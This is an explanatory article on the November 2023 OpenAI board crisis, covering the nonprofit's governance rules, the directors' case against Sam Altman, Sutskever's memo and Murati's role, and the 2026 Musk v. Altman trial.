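# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and the collapse of the coalition that removed Sam Altman

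## OpenAI's board, its powers and the five days in outline

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015. Eight years later a nonprofit's board still governed the company, which investors were ready to value at about $86 billion. On Friday 17 November 2023 four of the six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) announced that they had removed Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday Altman had the job back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who would stay on the board.

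The four directors had the legal power to remove Altman. No court or regulator overturned their decision, and no shareholder could have, but the directors gave way to people who had no vote. Understanding how this was possible requires knowing how OpenAI's leaders had set up the organisation.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, is a Delaware corporation without shares. Its certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, forbids any of its income or assets from going to a director, an officer or any other private person. This rule suits a charity, but it makes raising billions of dollars hard because investors have nothing to buy. So in 2019 OpenAI's leaders created a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit and sold stakes in it. They called it a "capped-profit" company because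 investors could earn only up to a set limit, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit.

By 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit owned and controlled a management company, which in turn controlled the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC. A holding company, whose owners included employees and investors, owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's board, rather than the holding company or Microsoft, had authority over the business.

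Brockman and Sutskever had explained publicly that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting OpenAI's charter, its statement of mission, ahead of financial returns, even if they lost their entire stake in the company. Directors of an ordinary company owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of loyalty, to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's charter instead says, in a line that Fortune (2023) quoted during the crisis, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

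Microsoft had invested $13 billion by Fortune's count, but it had no seat on the board. A backer of that size would normally ask for a seat and get one, as BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out, but a board with a mission instead of a profit motive did not need to offer one. The venture capital firms had no seats either. According to a second article in Fortune (2023), Altman had set up the structure himself to protect OpenAI from pressure from capital markets. Governance experts the magazine asked that week disagreed about whether the model could ever have worked. Jason Schloetzer, who teaches business at Georgetown University, thought it sensible given OpenAI's strategy.

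### The six directors and the rules for removing one

In November 2023 the board consisted of:

- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive
- Greg Brockman, co-founder, president and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute at Georgetown University
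- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur

D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were the independent directors, meaning they did not work for OpenAI. The board had nine members before three left in 2023 and were not replaced: Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, both venture investors, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. On a board of nine, the four directors who signed Altman's removal would have been one vote short of a majority.

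In a company with shares, the shareholders choose the directors and can dismiss them. In many nonprofits, a body of members does this. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, which form part of the California filing, the directors were the only members. Only they could elect or remove directors or amend the bylaws, and they could remove a director at any time, with or without cause. The certificate of incorporation provides for no members at all, but under either document, nobody outside the board had a vote.

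They could do it in two ways. The first was at a meeting, which the president or any two directors could call by giving every director at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post. That would have given Altman and Brockman two days to win back one of the four. The second was by written consent. Members could act "without a meeting, without prior notice, and without a vote" as soon as enough of them had signed to carry the motion at a meeting with everyone present. With six directors, that meant four signatures, which was the number Altman's opponents had.

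Altman's job as chief executive was separate from his seat on the board. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, according to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in 2026. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) summarises his analysis. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter and no authority on corporate law, but the rule it reports fits what happened. The four also removed Brockman from the board. Fan and Nguyen, in a law review article, note that Brockman was not part of the meeting and lost the chairmanship but kept his post as president. With Altman and Brockman gone, the four were the only directors left.

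A majority of the four-member board was three, so after the removal any one director could change sides and the other three could still legally act for the board. Only directors could remove directors, so anyone who wanted Altman back had to get them to agree.

The 2016 bylaws may differ from those in force in 2023. They limit the board to seven members, but it had nine at the start of 2023, so the directors had evidently amended something. Press accounts in November 2023 nonetheless treated the clause on written consent as still in force, and neither Altman nor Brockman had the notice that a meeting would have required. OpenAI has since replaced the whole arrangement. In October 2025 it formed a new for-profit company, in which the nonprofit received a 26 percent stake and Microsoft 27 percent. By Schizer's reading, dismissing the chief executive now requires two-thirds of that company's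 non-employee directors.

### Whose cooperation the removal needed

A majority of the nonprofit's directors held formal control of OpenAI, the legal power to decide. Practical control is the ability to have a decision carried out by the people who do the work and supply the money and computing. In most companies the two overlap a good deal, because the shareholders who elect the board also provide the capital. OpenAI's founders deliberately separated them. The board could decide against the wishes of every investor and employee, but it would then need the employees to keep working and the investors to keep paying.

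For the removal to last, the directors needed a coalition, and most of its members had no vote. The directors had to stay united and find a replacement for Altman who would take the job, keep it and be accepted by the staff. They also needed the senior managers, who ran the company day to day and would have to explain the decision to everyone under them. The roughly 770 employees mattered because their skills were most of what OpenAI had, and they could take those skills to another employer. Finally, the directors needed Microsoft, which provided part of its investment as credits for the use of its computers. Microsoft could not outvote the directors, but OpenAI would have struggled to train or run its models without it.

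Some of these parties mattered more than others, and their actions affected one another. One interim chief executive, who wanted Altman back, was also a senior manager with influence over the staff. Microsoft's job offer made it less risky for employees to threaten to leave.

### The events of 16 to 22 November 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | Sutskever asks Altman by text message to join a call at noon the next day. |
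| Thursday 16 November | Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, learns that the directors are about to remove Altman. |
| Friday 17 November | The four directors tell Altman on a video call that they have removed him. |
| Friday 17 November | Sutskever tells Brockman that he is off the board but keeps his job as president. |
| Friday 17 November | OpenAI announces the removal and names Murati interim chief executive. |
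| Friday 17 November | Brockman resigns, as do the researchers Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. |
| Saturday 18 November | The directors discuss terms for Altman's return. |
| Sunday 19 November | Altman and Brockman go to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. |
| Sunday 19 November | The board appoints Emmett Shear, former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. |
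| Monday 20 November | Overnight, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announces that Microsoft will hire Altman and Brockman. |
| Monday 20 November | Employees publish the staff letter, which 745 of about 770 eventually sign, threatening to leave unless the board resigns and Altman returns. |
| Monday 20 November | Sutskever signs the staff letter and apologises in public. |
| Tuesday 21 November | OpenAI announces an agreement for Altman to return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. |
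| Wednesday 22 November | Altman is chief executive again. |

### What the evidence consists of

The public had little information at the time. The board's announcement referred to a "deliberative review process" and gave one reason for removing Altman, that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no examples. An internal memo that reached the press ruled out malfeasance. The rest of what was known came from social media posts by the people involved and from newspaper reports with unnamed sources, many of whom were taking part in the negotiations and had a reason to talk.

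Less became public over the next two years than one might expect. As part of the settlement, Altman agreed to an investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale conducted. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the investigation's conclusion that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", but it released no written report. Toner gave her account in an interview that May, making the first detailed allegations by any of the four.

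Most of what has come out since emerged through *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and moved the dispute to federal court that August, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning itself into a business. Altman's removal was a side issue, but a magistrate judge ruled it relevant, so lawyers could ask witnesses about it in depositions, where testimony is given under oath and transcribed before trial. Sutskever's deposition, on 1 October 2025, brought to light the Sutskever memo, 52 pages of complaints and screenshots about Altman that Sutskever had sent to the independent directors. The trial was held in Oakland in the spring of 2026. *The jury leaves us hanging*, published by Local News Matters, reports 11 days of live testimony, more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits.

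The public record is still incomplete. Sutskever's lawyers marked his deposition highly confidential from the start, and the transcript that circulated late in 2025 contains only excerpts. It skips from page 132 to 166 and from page 169 to 300, and the second gap comes shortly after Musk's lawyer asks why the board agreed to resign. Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman, and when the lawyer asked who had a copy, he answered "various lawyers". Some court papers are also redacted, including the public version of OpenAI's motion asking the judge to decide several of Musk's claims without a trial (OpenAI, 2025).

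The witnesses' credibility is also in question, because nearly all of them had something to gain or lose. Musk, the plaintiff, owns a competing AI developer, and in early 2025 he and a group of investors tried to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97 billion. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, dismissed the case as the work of a competitor who had not got his way. Altman and Brockman were defendants, and Brockman's share of OpenAI was by then worth about $30 billion, according to Local News Matters. Microsoft, also a defendant, was one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

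The former insiders are not neutral either. Sutskever and Murati have both founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever had also held equity in OpenAI, and at his deposition he declined, on his lawyer's instructions, to say what it was worth in November 2023. He assumed OpenAI was paying that lawyer but was not certain. D'Angelo stayed on the board that took Altman back, and has reason to defend both the removal and the return. Toner and McCauley had no such financial interest, but they lost their seats over the decision and their reputations depend on how people judge it.

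The testimony is still useful, but a message written during the five days, with no lawsuit in view, is usually better evidence than a recollection two years later. Testimony that hurts the witness also counts for more than testimony that helps. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone and had signed the removal, so he was criticising his own actions when he testified that "the process was rushed" and put this down to the board's inexperience.

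### What the trial decided

Musk had originally brought 26 claims. In an April 2026 filing, OpenAI (2026) said four were set for trial against it and its leaders, two of them for fraud. Two claims remained by the verdict. For breach of charitable trust, Musk argued that his donations of about $38 million had bound OpenAI to remain a charity. For unjust enrichment, he argued that the defendants had kept gains that were not rightly theirs. Microsoft faced a related claim of aiding the breach. Musk wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion.

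On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on another claim that had failed. The jury was only advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she accepted the verdict the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

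The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026). Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), said the case left unanswered the central question of how free a nonprofit is to restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. Musk announced an appeal, which may be hard to win because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and because the judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's antitrust claims were not part of this trial and could still lead to a second one, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).

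The court did not rule on the board's 2023 removal of Altman, and no claim before the jury depended on whether the four directors had acted lawfully or had good grounds. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk did ask for Altman to be removed from OpenAI's board. A verdict in Musk's favour might have led a judge to consider whether Altman was fit to serve on it, but the finding on timing defeated that request along with the rest.

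The jurors heard about November 2023 as evidence of Altman's character. Musk's lawyers argued throughout that the removal showed even OpenAI's own board had not trusted Altman, and in closing their lead counsel, Steven Molo, told the jury that the defendants could not win if it did not believe Altman. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, answered that every other important witness had backed up Altman, while no person or document backed up Musk. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports both speeches. The jurors never had to choose between the two arguments. The testimony about the five days was given under oath, and some of it has been through hostile questioning, but no judge or jury has decided whether Altman misled the board.

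## How four directors came to agree on removing Altman

By November 2023 Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At his deposition he would not call this planning, because for most of that time he saw no way to do it. When Sarah Eddy, the OpenAI lawyer questioning him, asked what he had been waiting for, he answered that he needed a majority of the board to be "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, which made such a majority possible.

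### The departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd

The three left for unrelated reasons. Hoffman stepped down to avoid conflicts with Inflection, his own AI startup (Fortune, 2025). Hurd ran for the Republican presidential nomination that year. Zilis, who has children with Musk, left because of him. On 25 February 2023, Altman phoned to tell her she had to go. Later that day she texted a friend that she had to resign from OpenAI's board and that "E's effort has become well known", apparently meaning Musk's plans for an AI company. The text became an exhibit at the trial.

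That phone call may have lost Altman a vote. On the day the board removed him, Zilis texted him her support and said she had no idea what was going on. If any two of the three had stayed and backed Altman, the board would have had eight members, and his opponents' four votes would not have been a majority.

The remaining directors disagreed for months about whom to appoint to the empty seats. If two new members sympathetic to Altman had joined, the board would have had eight members, and four votes would no longer have been enough to remove him. Altman and Brockman would have needed other directors' votes to elect such members, but anyone who wanted Altman out still had some reason to act before the board filled the vacancies.

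Being willing to dismiss Altman also required much more than not being friendly with him, and the four were not a natural group. Sutskever testified that he had not often dealt with either Toner or McCauley in 2023. Toner said in video testimony that one starting point for the decision was Sutskever getting in touch to confide some of his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

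### What the independent directors already held against Altman

The people Sutskever was talking to had complaints of their own. Toner listed hers in a 2024 interview on the TED AI Show podcast, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said the directors had no warning of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She said he gave them inaccurate information on several occasions about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

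The ChatGPT example is weaker than it first sounds. Toner said at the trial that she was not surprised to find out about ChatGPT from screenshots, because she was used to the board not being well informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge. Having tolerated this for years, the board would find it hard to explain why one more instance justified dismissing Altman.

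The complaint about safety information is more serious, and some of the detail comes from *The Optimist*, a book about Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. According to a summary of Hagey's account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors about the safety board's decisions in the winter of 2022. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) adds that the directors discovered he had misrepresented the approvals for enhancements to GPT-4 and had not told them about a Microsoft test in India. Both pages are second-hand summaries of one reporter's work, but they fit what Toner has said publicly. If they are right, the directors found that Altman had misinformed them about safety, the subject that a board with OpenAI's mission had most reason to care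 about.

McCauley had been a director since November 2018 and, by her own account, was at first cautiously optimistic about the nonprofit structure. In video testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. She said his behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events" and that other people at the company copied his dishonesty. She also doubted that the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the business, and she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. She seems to have worried about the board's ability to oversee the company as much as about any particular lie.

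D'Angelo's role is known mainly from what the others have said. Sutskever recalled D'Angelo asking him whether he had screenshots, which suggests that D'Angelo wanted evidence before he acted. Toner said that "all four of us" had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them, but that is her account of what D'Angelo thought.

Toner conceded that Altman could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident. At the trial she described the grounds as "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. People often lose trust in someone this way, and a board that relies mainly on the chief executive for information cannot work well once it has stopped believing him. But such a case is hard to prove to anyone who was not there, because each incident looks minor and the conclusion depends on having seen them all.

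Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the testimony portraying him as dishonest. When Toner gave her examples in 2024, Bret Taylor, who became the board's chairman after the crisis, did not address them. He instead cited the WilmerHale investigation's conclusion that the earlier board had not acted because of worries about OpenAI's finances, how fast it was moving, whether its products were safe and secure, or what it had told customers, investors and business partners. That conclusion is compatible with most of what Toner said, because her main accusation was that Altman misled the directors, and Taylor's list does not include statements to the board.

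### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published a research paper for policymakers that seemed critical of OpenAI and more favorable to Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. Altman was unhappy about the paper, which came out while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data.

Toner says the problem was that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board, and that the paper's contents had nothing to do with his removal. She dates the lying to late October, when the directors were already talking "pretty seriously" about firing him, so by her account it strengthened an existing case. Transformer notes that earlier reporting in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal matches her account of the lying.

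Sutskever testified that he found the paper a strange thing for Toner to have written, and thought that publishing it as a director was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He and Altman had discussed asking her to leave. When Eddy asked whether he had supported the idea, he said, "At least at one point, I expressed support."

This is odd behaviour for someone who had wanted Altman gone for a year and needed Toner's vote to remove him. Sutskever may have thought the paper was wrong. He may also have agreed with Altman to hide his wish to remove him. He gave no date for the conversation and said he did not remember the specifics, so his testimony does not establish his reason.

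With Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in favour of removing Toner, Altman needed only D'Angelo or McCauley to join them. If he had succeeded, the remaining five directors could still have dismissed him, but only if Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley all voted to do so. The independent directors had just watched Altman try to change the board's membership, and they could reasonably expect him to try again if he learned what they were discussing.

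Eddy also used the paper to suggest another motive. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation also associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever knew only vaguely of Toner's connection. The link to Anthropic is indirect, and it does not explain why D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever also signed.

### The Sutskever memo

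Toner said most of the decisive conversations took place in October, when two executives began describing their experiences with Altman. They spoke of a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse", said he was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and thought he would not change. They supported their account with screenshots and other documents. Toner did not name the executives. Transformer takes one to be Murati, and the other was quite possibly Sutskever, who was an executive as well as a director and also supplied screenshots.

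When Toner and McCauley defended the removal in The Economist in May 2024, they wrote that "senior leaders" had shared grave concerns about a "toxic culture of lying". "Senior leaders" suggests that several managers had each reached the same view. But according to the deposition, Sutskever had taken much of his evidence from Murati, so the board may have had fewer independent sources, and weaker evidence, than that wording suggests.

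Sutskever wrote his memo because the independent directors asked him to. After he had talked to them about Altman, one of them, "most likely" D'Angelo, or perhaps all three, asked him to collect supporting screenshots. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) suggests a much longer effort, but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports from the same testimony that Sutskever had been *thinking* about his concerns for about a year. Bloomberg's version fits his deposition better, because there he describes compiling the document on request, mostly from material that came from someone else.

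On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. The rest consists of examples. Sutskever said his method was to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence", and he believed he had been "pretty careful".

Eddy then went through the examples asking where each had come from. The table sets out five of the claims she raised.

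| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, including all the screenshots | Kwon. Sutskever did not ask him. |
| Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | Lightcap. Sutskever did not ask him. |
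| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Murati, including her written review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who had been at meetings between the two. Sutskever did not ask her. |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman. Sutskever did not ask him. |
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever's own experience | Pachocki. |

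The directors could have questioned more people. In the memo, Sutskever suggested that they talk to two researchers, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had, and he had not discussed it with the other directors. He also listed another employee, Peter Welinder, as a witness, but to his knowledge no director spoke to Welinder about these matters. Asked why he had not approached the people he named, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." Of Murati, he said, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me."

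Some of the complaints were also old, or were odd reasons to blame Altman. One concerned Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair and faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them, when he should have rejected them outright. That behavior fits a manager who avoids conflict better than a dishonest one. The Pachocki episode is better supported because Sutskever was there. Even so, Pachocki resigned in protest within hours of the removal, so he evidently did not think that what Altman had told him justified it.

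The charge about GPT-4 Turbo has held up best. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, also reports that Murati said Altman was "not always" candid with her, undermined her in her job and pitted executives against each other. These are the three accusations on the memo's first page. Her testimony shows that Sutskever did not misunderstand or exaggerate what she told him, but it is not independent corroboration, because she had supplied most of the memo's material.

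Sutskever himself said he did not know whether the Turbo model had gone through the safety board in the end, or whether Altman had been for or against it. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though he had believed at the time that he did. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". Eddy was acting for OpenAI and wanted the memo to look careless, but Sutskever's admissions deserve weight because they count against his own work. So does his answer, in the same exchange, that he had not since learned any facts that changed his view. He repeated the central accusation to the jury in May 2026, adding that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". Reuters reports that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by then, so he had a financial reason not to call its chief executive a liar.

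Checking the Turbo charge in a single conversation with Kwon might have given the directors a finding they could defend in public, rather than only Murati's word. David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, said that no board could accept a chief executive releasing a model without review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts. The directors in 2023 faced the same accusation and had more time and better access to establish whether it was true.

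Sutskever sent the finished memo, the main written case against Altman, to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley by disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to the full board, which would have included Altman and Brockman. Sutskever testified that if Altman had become aware of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He thought he had probably shown Murati the final version, but nobody else at OpenAI saw it before the directors did. TBPN Digest describes the files as self-destructing PDFs that Sutskever sent to Toner through Gmail.

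Sutskever also wrote a similar document about Brockman and sent it to the directors. Musk's lawyers demanded a copy after the deposition. In October 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers upheld an order that Sutskever produce it, writing that the board had reviewed it before firing Altman (MLex, *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk*, 2025). At the trial Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, told the court that Sutskever had criticised Brockman as a manager in a memo and that the board removed Brockman from his seat shortly afterwards (Lopatto, 2026). According to TBPN Digest, Murati also told the directors that Brockman went around her to deal directly with Altman. These complaints gave the directors a reason to remove Brockman from the board, besides the fact that he would have voted with Altman.

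The second memo probably also explains why accounts of the first differ in length. In the deposition, the memo about Altman runs to 52 pages. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents compiled by Sutskever. The New Yorker's figure covers "memos" in the plural. If one of these is the Brockman memo, the other 18 or so pages would be about Brockman and the two counts would agree. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", which is close to how Sutskever described his own method.

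### Secrecy or consultation

By early November the independent directors had Sutskever's vote, the executives' accounts and their own grievances against Altman. They did not put the complaints to him and set conditions for his staying, hire outside lawyers to investigate, or sound out a few senior managers and Microsoft first. Toner says they told almost no one in advance except their legal team.

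Toner defends this by saying that as soon as Altman had "any inkling" of what was coming, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board, and they would never reach a vote. Sutskever gave nearly the same reason under oath for keeping the memo from Altman. The fear was reasonable. Altman had recently tried to get Toner off the board, and now he needed to persuade just one of the four to change sides. The directors also saw no point in warning him, since the two executives had told them that giving Altman feedback was useless.

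Secrecy was a good way to win the vote, but the directors also needed support for the decision afterward. Microsoft and the managers who would have to explain the decision to their teams had no time to prepare. The people named in the memo were largely those whose support the board would want a day later. Talking to Kwon, Lightcap or McGrew beforehand would have tested the evidence and shown the directors how senior staff felt about Altman.

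Sutskever, at least, badly misjudged how employees would react. Hagey had written that he expected them to cheer. Sutskever denied this at the deposition, but said that he had "not expected them to feel strongly either way". Someone who believed that would have seen little downside to secrecy, since employees who wouldn't mind didn't need to be prepared. If the directors relied on anyone's sense of the company's mood, it was probably his or Murati's. He had worked with the employees for years, whereas Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time and attended only some board meetings in person.

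Murati complicates any simple account of the secrecy. Sutskever told the jury that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". She had supplied most of the screenshots. The directors could therefore have asked a senior manager who knew the complaints well how the staff would react, who might follow Altman out, and what she would do herself. They used her as a source of evidence about Altman without making sure she supported removing him, and within days she was working for his return.

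Wider consultation was risky because word of any extra conversation could have reached Altman. Some of the people in the memo were close to him or to Brockman, and an employee asked by a director whether the chief executive lies would guess why. But the directors could have kept their plan secret until the vote and investigated afterwards. With four signatures, they had the power to put Altman on leave, announce an inquiry and have outside lawyers question the witnesses before making the removal permanent. By then Altman could not have blocked them. He might have campaigned just as hard against a suspension, and the staff might have backed him just as quickly, but it would have been easier to ask employees and Microsoft to wait for the result of an inquiry than to accept a final decision on trust. OpenAI's eventual investigation took place after Altman had returned as chief executive.

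Toner said the directors discussed removing Altman "very intensively over the course of several weeks". Sutskever later said that an inexperienced board had rushed the process. Both can be true, because the four seem to have spent those weeks on whether Altman should go, and Toner's account of that period includes little about what would happen after he left. Sutskever contributed considerably to the rush himself, since nobody checked the memo he wrote.

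Toner and McCauley have continued to defend the decision. In December 2023 Toner said the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident* (Robison, 2023). In their Economist article the following May, both stood by the decision and again cited what senior leaders had told them, Business Insider reported. These statements defend the reasons for removing Altman. The only defence of how the directors did it is Toner's argument that an open process would have failed before it reached a vote. She may well be right, but that does not explain why they had prepared so little for the day after.

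All four directors signed on Thursday 16 November, according to The Verge (2026), the day before they told Altman.

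## The search for a chief executive to replace him

The four directors also made Mira Murati interim chief executive in the document they signed that Thursday. She was the natural choice because she knew the staff and the technology, and she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, so the directors could assume she understood why they were dismissing him.

By Sunday evening Murati was exchanging texts with Altman about how to get him back, and the directors were about to appoint OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Over the weekend the directors also approached several outsiders and discussed a merger with Anthropic.

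### What Murati had complained about

Murati's complaints about Altman went back more than a year. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes a document dated 30 September 2022 in which she listed them, apparently for Altman to read. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals "generates chaos and churn", and that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything fast, because managers were constantly under pressure to change priorities and move people around. She also objected to the company's main goal of reaching $100 million in revenue, and said Altman thought it didn't matter how they got there.

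She also complained about how Altman dealt with her. She wanted to hear his concerns from him, because finding out from other people undermined her as a leader. He would often tell her that some team or person was failing, but also that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She proposed that he "get informed" by coming to her when he was unsure how something was going and setting up detailed reviews until he understood it. She also wanted him to propose changes through official channels.

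All of these remedies depended on Altman staying. The passages Field quotes from the document don't accuse him of lying. A year later Murati was passing Sutskever screenshots for a memo that did accuse Altman of lying, so either her complaints had become more serious or she had become more willing to voice them. She also took her doubts to directors herself, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the board had materially advanced the directors' own concerns.

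In her deposition, which the jury watched in May 2026, Murati stood by the criticisms but described them as "completely management related". She said she had a very hard job in a complicated organisation and was asking Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her. Her main concern was that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said the issue was not safety but "Sam creating chaos", according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

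This is hard to reconcile with the most serious item she gave Sutskever, the claim about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Murati could answer that she objected to being misled, whatever the subject. But the subject mattered a great deal to directors whose job was to oversee safety. They may have concluded from the screenshots that OpenAI needed a new chief executive, while Murati may have concluded from the same screenshots that Altman needed to behave better.

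### Murati as interim chief executive

The directors needed Murati to support their decision as well as hold the title. Employees who trusted her would want to know whether she agreed with it, and she could have told them that she had raised some of the concerns behind it, but she did not. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the removal, and seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor.

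According to Toner, Murati told the board that she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out and failed to see, whether deliberately or not, that her own support could do a great deal to make the decision legitimate.

Murati wanted the board to make the decision credible before she endorsed it, while the board was relying on her endorsement to make it credible. Both positions were reasonable, but the directors should have found out about Murati's before Friday, while they could still have acted on it.

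Toner's remark probably exaggerates how much Murati could have done. Brockman and three researchers resigned on the first day, before anyone could have known which side she would take, and many employees were loyal to Altman for reasons that had nothing to do with her. Toner also has an interest in this explanation, since it shifts some of the blame from the directors to Murati. But probably no one else at OpenAI could have helped the board as much by publicly supporting it. Sutskever, as a director, was already known to be on its side.

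The four directors who dismissed Altman had put Murati in his place, but she used the job to rehire him at some point over the weekend, within days of his dismissal. When Altman later asked her by text whether D'Angelo knew about this, she said yes.

Murati also sent Microsoft's Satya Nadella a series of texts between 17 and 20 November, few of which he answered. On Sunday the board issued a statement standing by its decision, and Murati told Nadella she was "not putting [her] name on this", which Field takes to mean that statement. Nadella now knew that she wouldn't sign the board's defence of her own appointment, a refusal that made her of little use to the board as interim chief executive.

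### The 78 texts with Altman

The 78 texts that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning, became an exhibit at the trial. At the start, D'Angelo was still looking for a compromise. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work and that they needed to start preparing a "plan b".

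Later Altman asked Murati whether things were going "directionally good or bad", because Nadella and others were anxious. She replied, "Sam this is very bad". Fortune (2026) reports that her reply inspired countless memes after the jury saw it. Field puts the exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning. That may not be San Francisco time, because Murati went on to say that the board still wanted to appoint a new chief executive that night, and it appointed Shear on Sunday.

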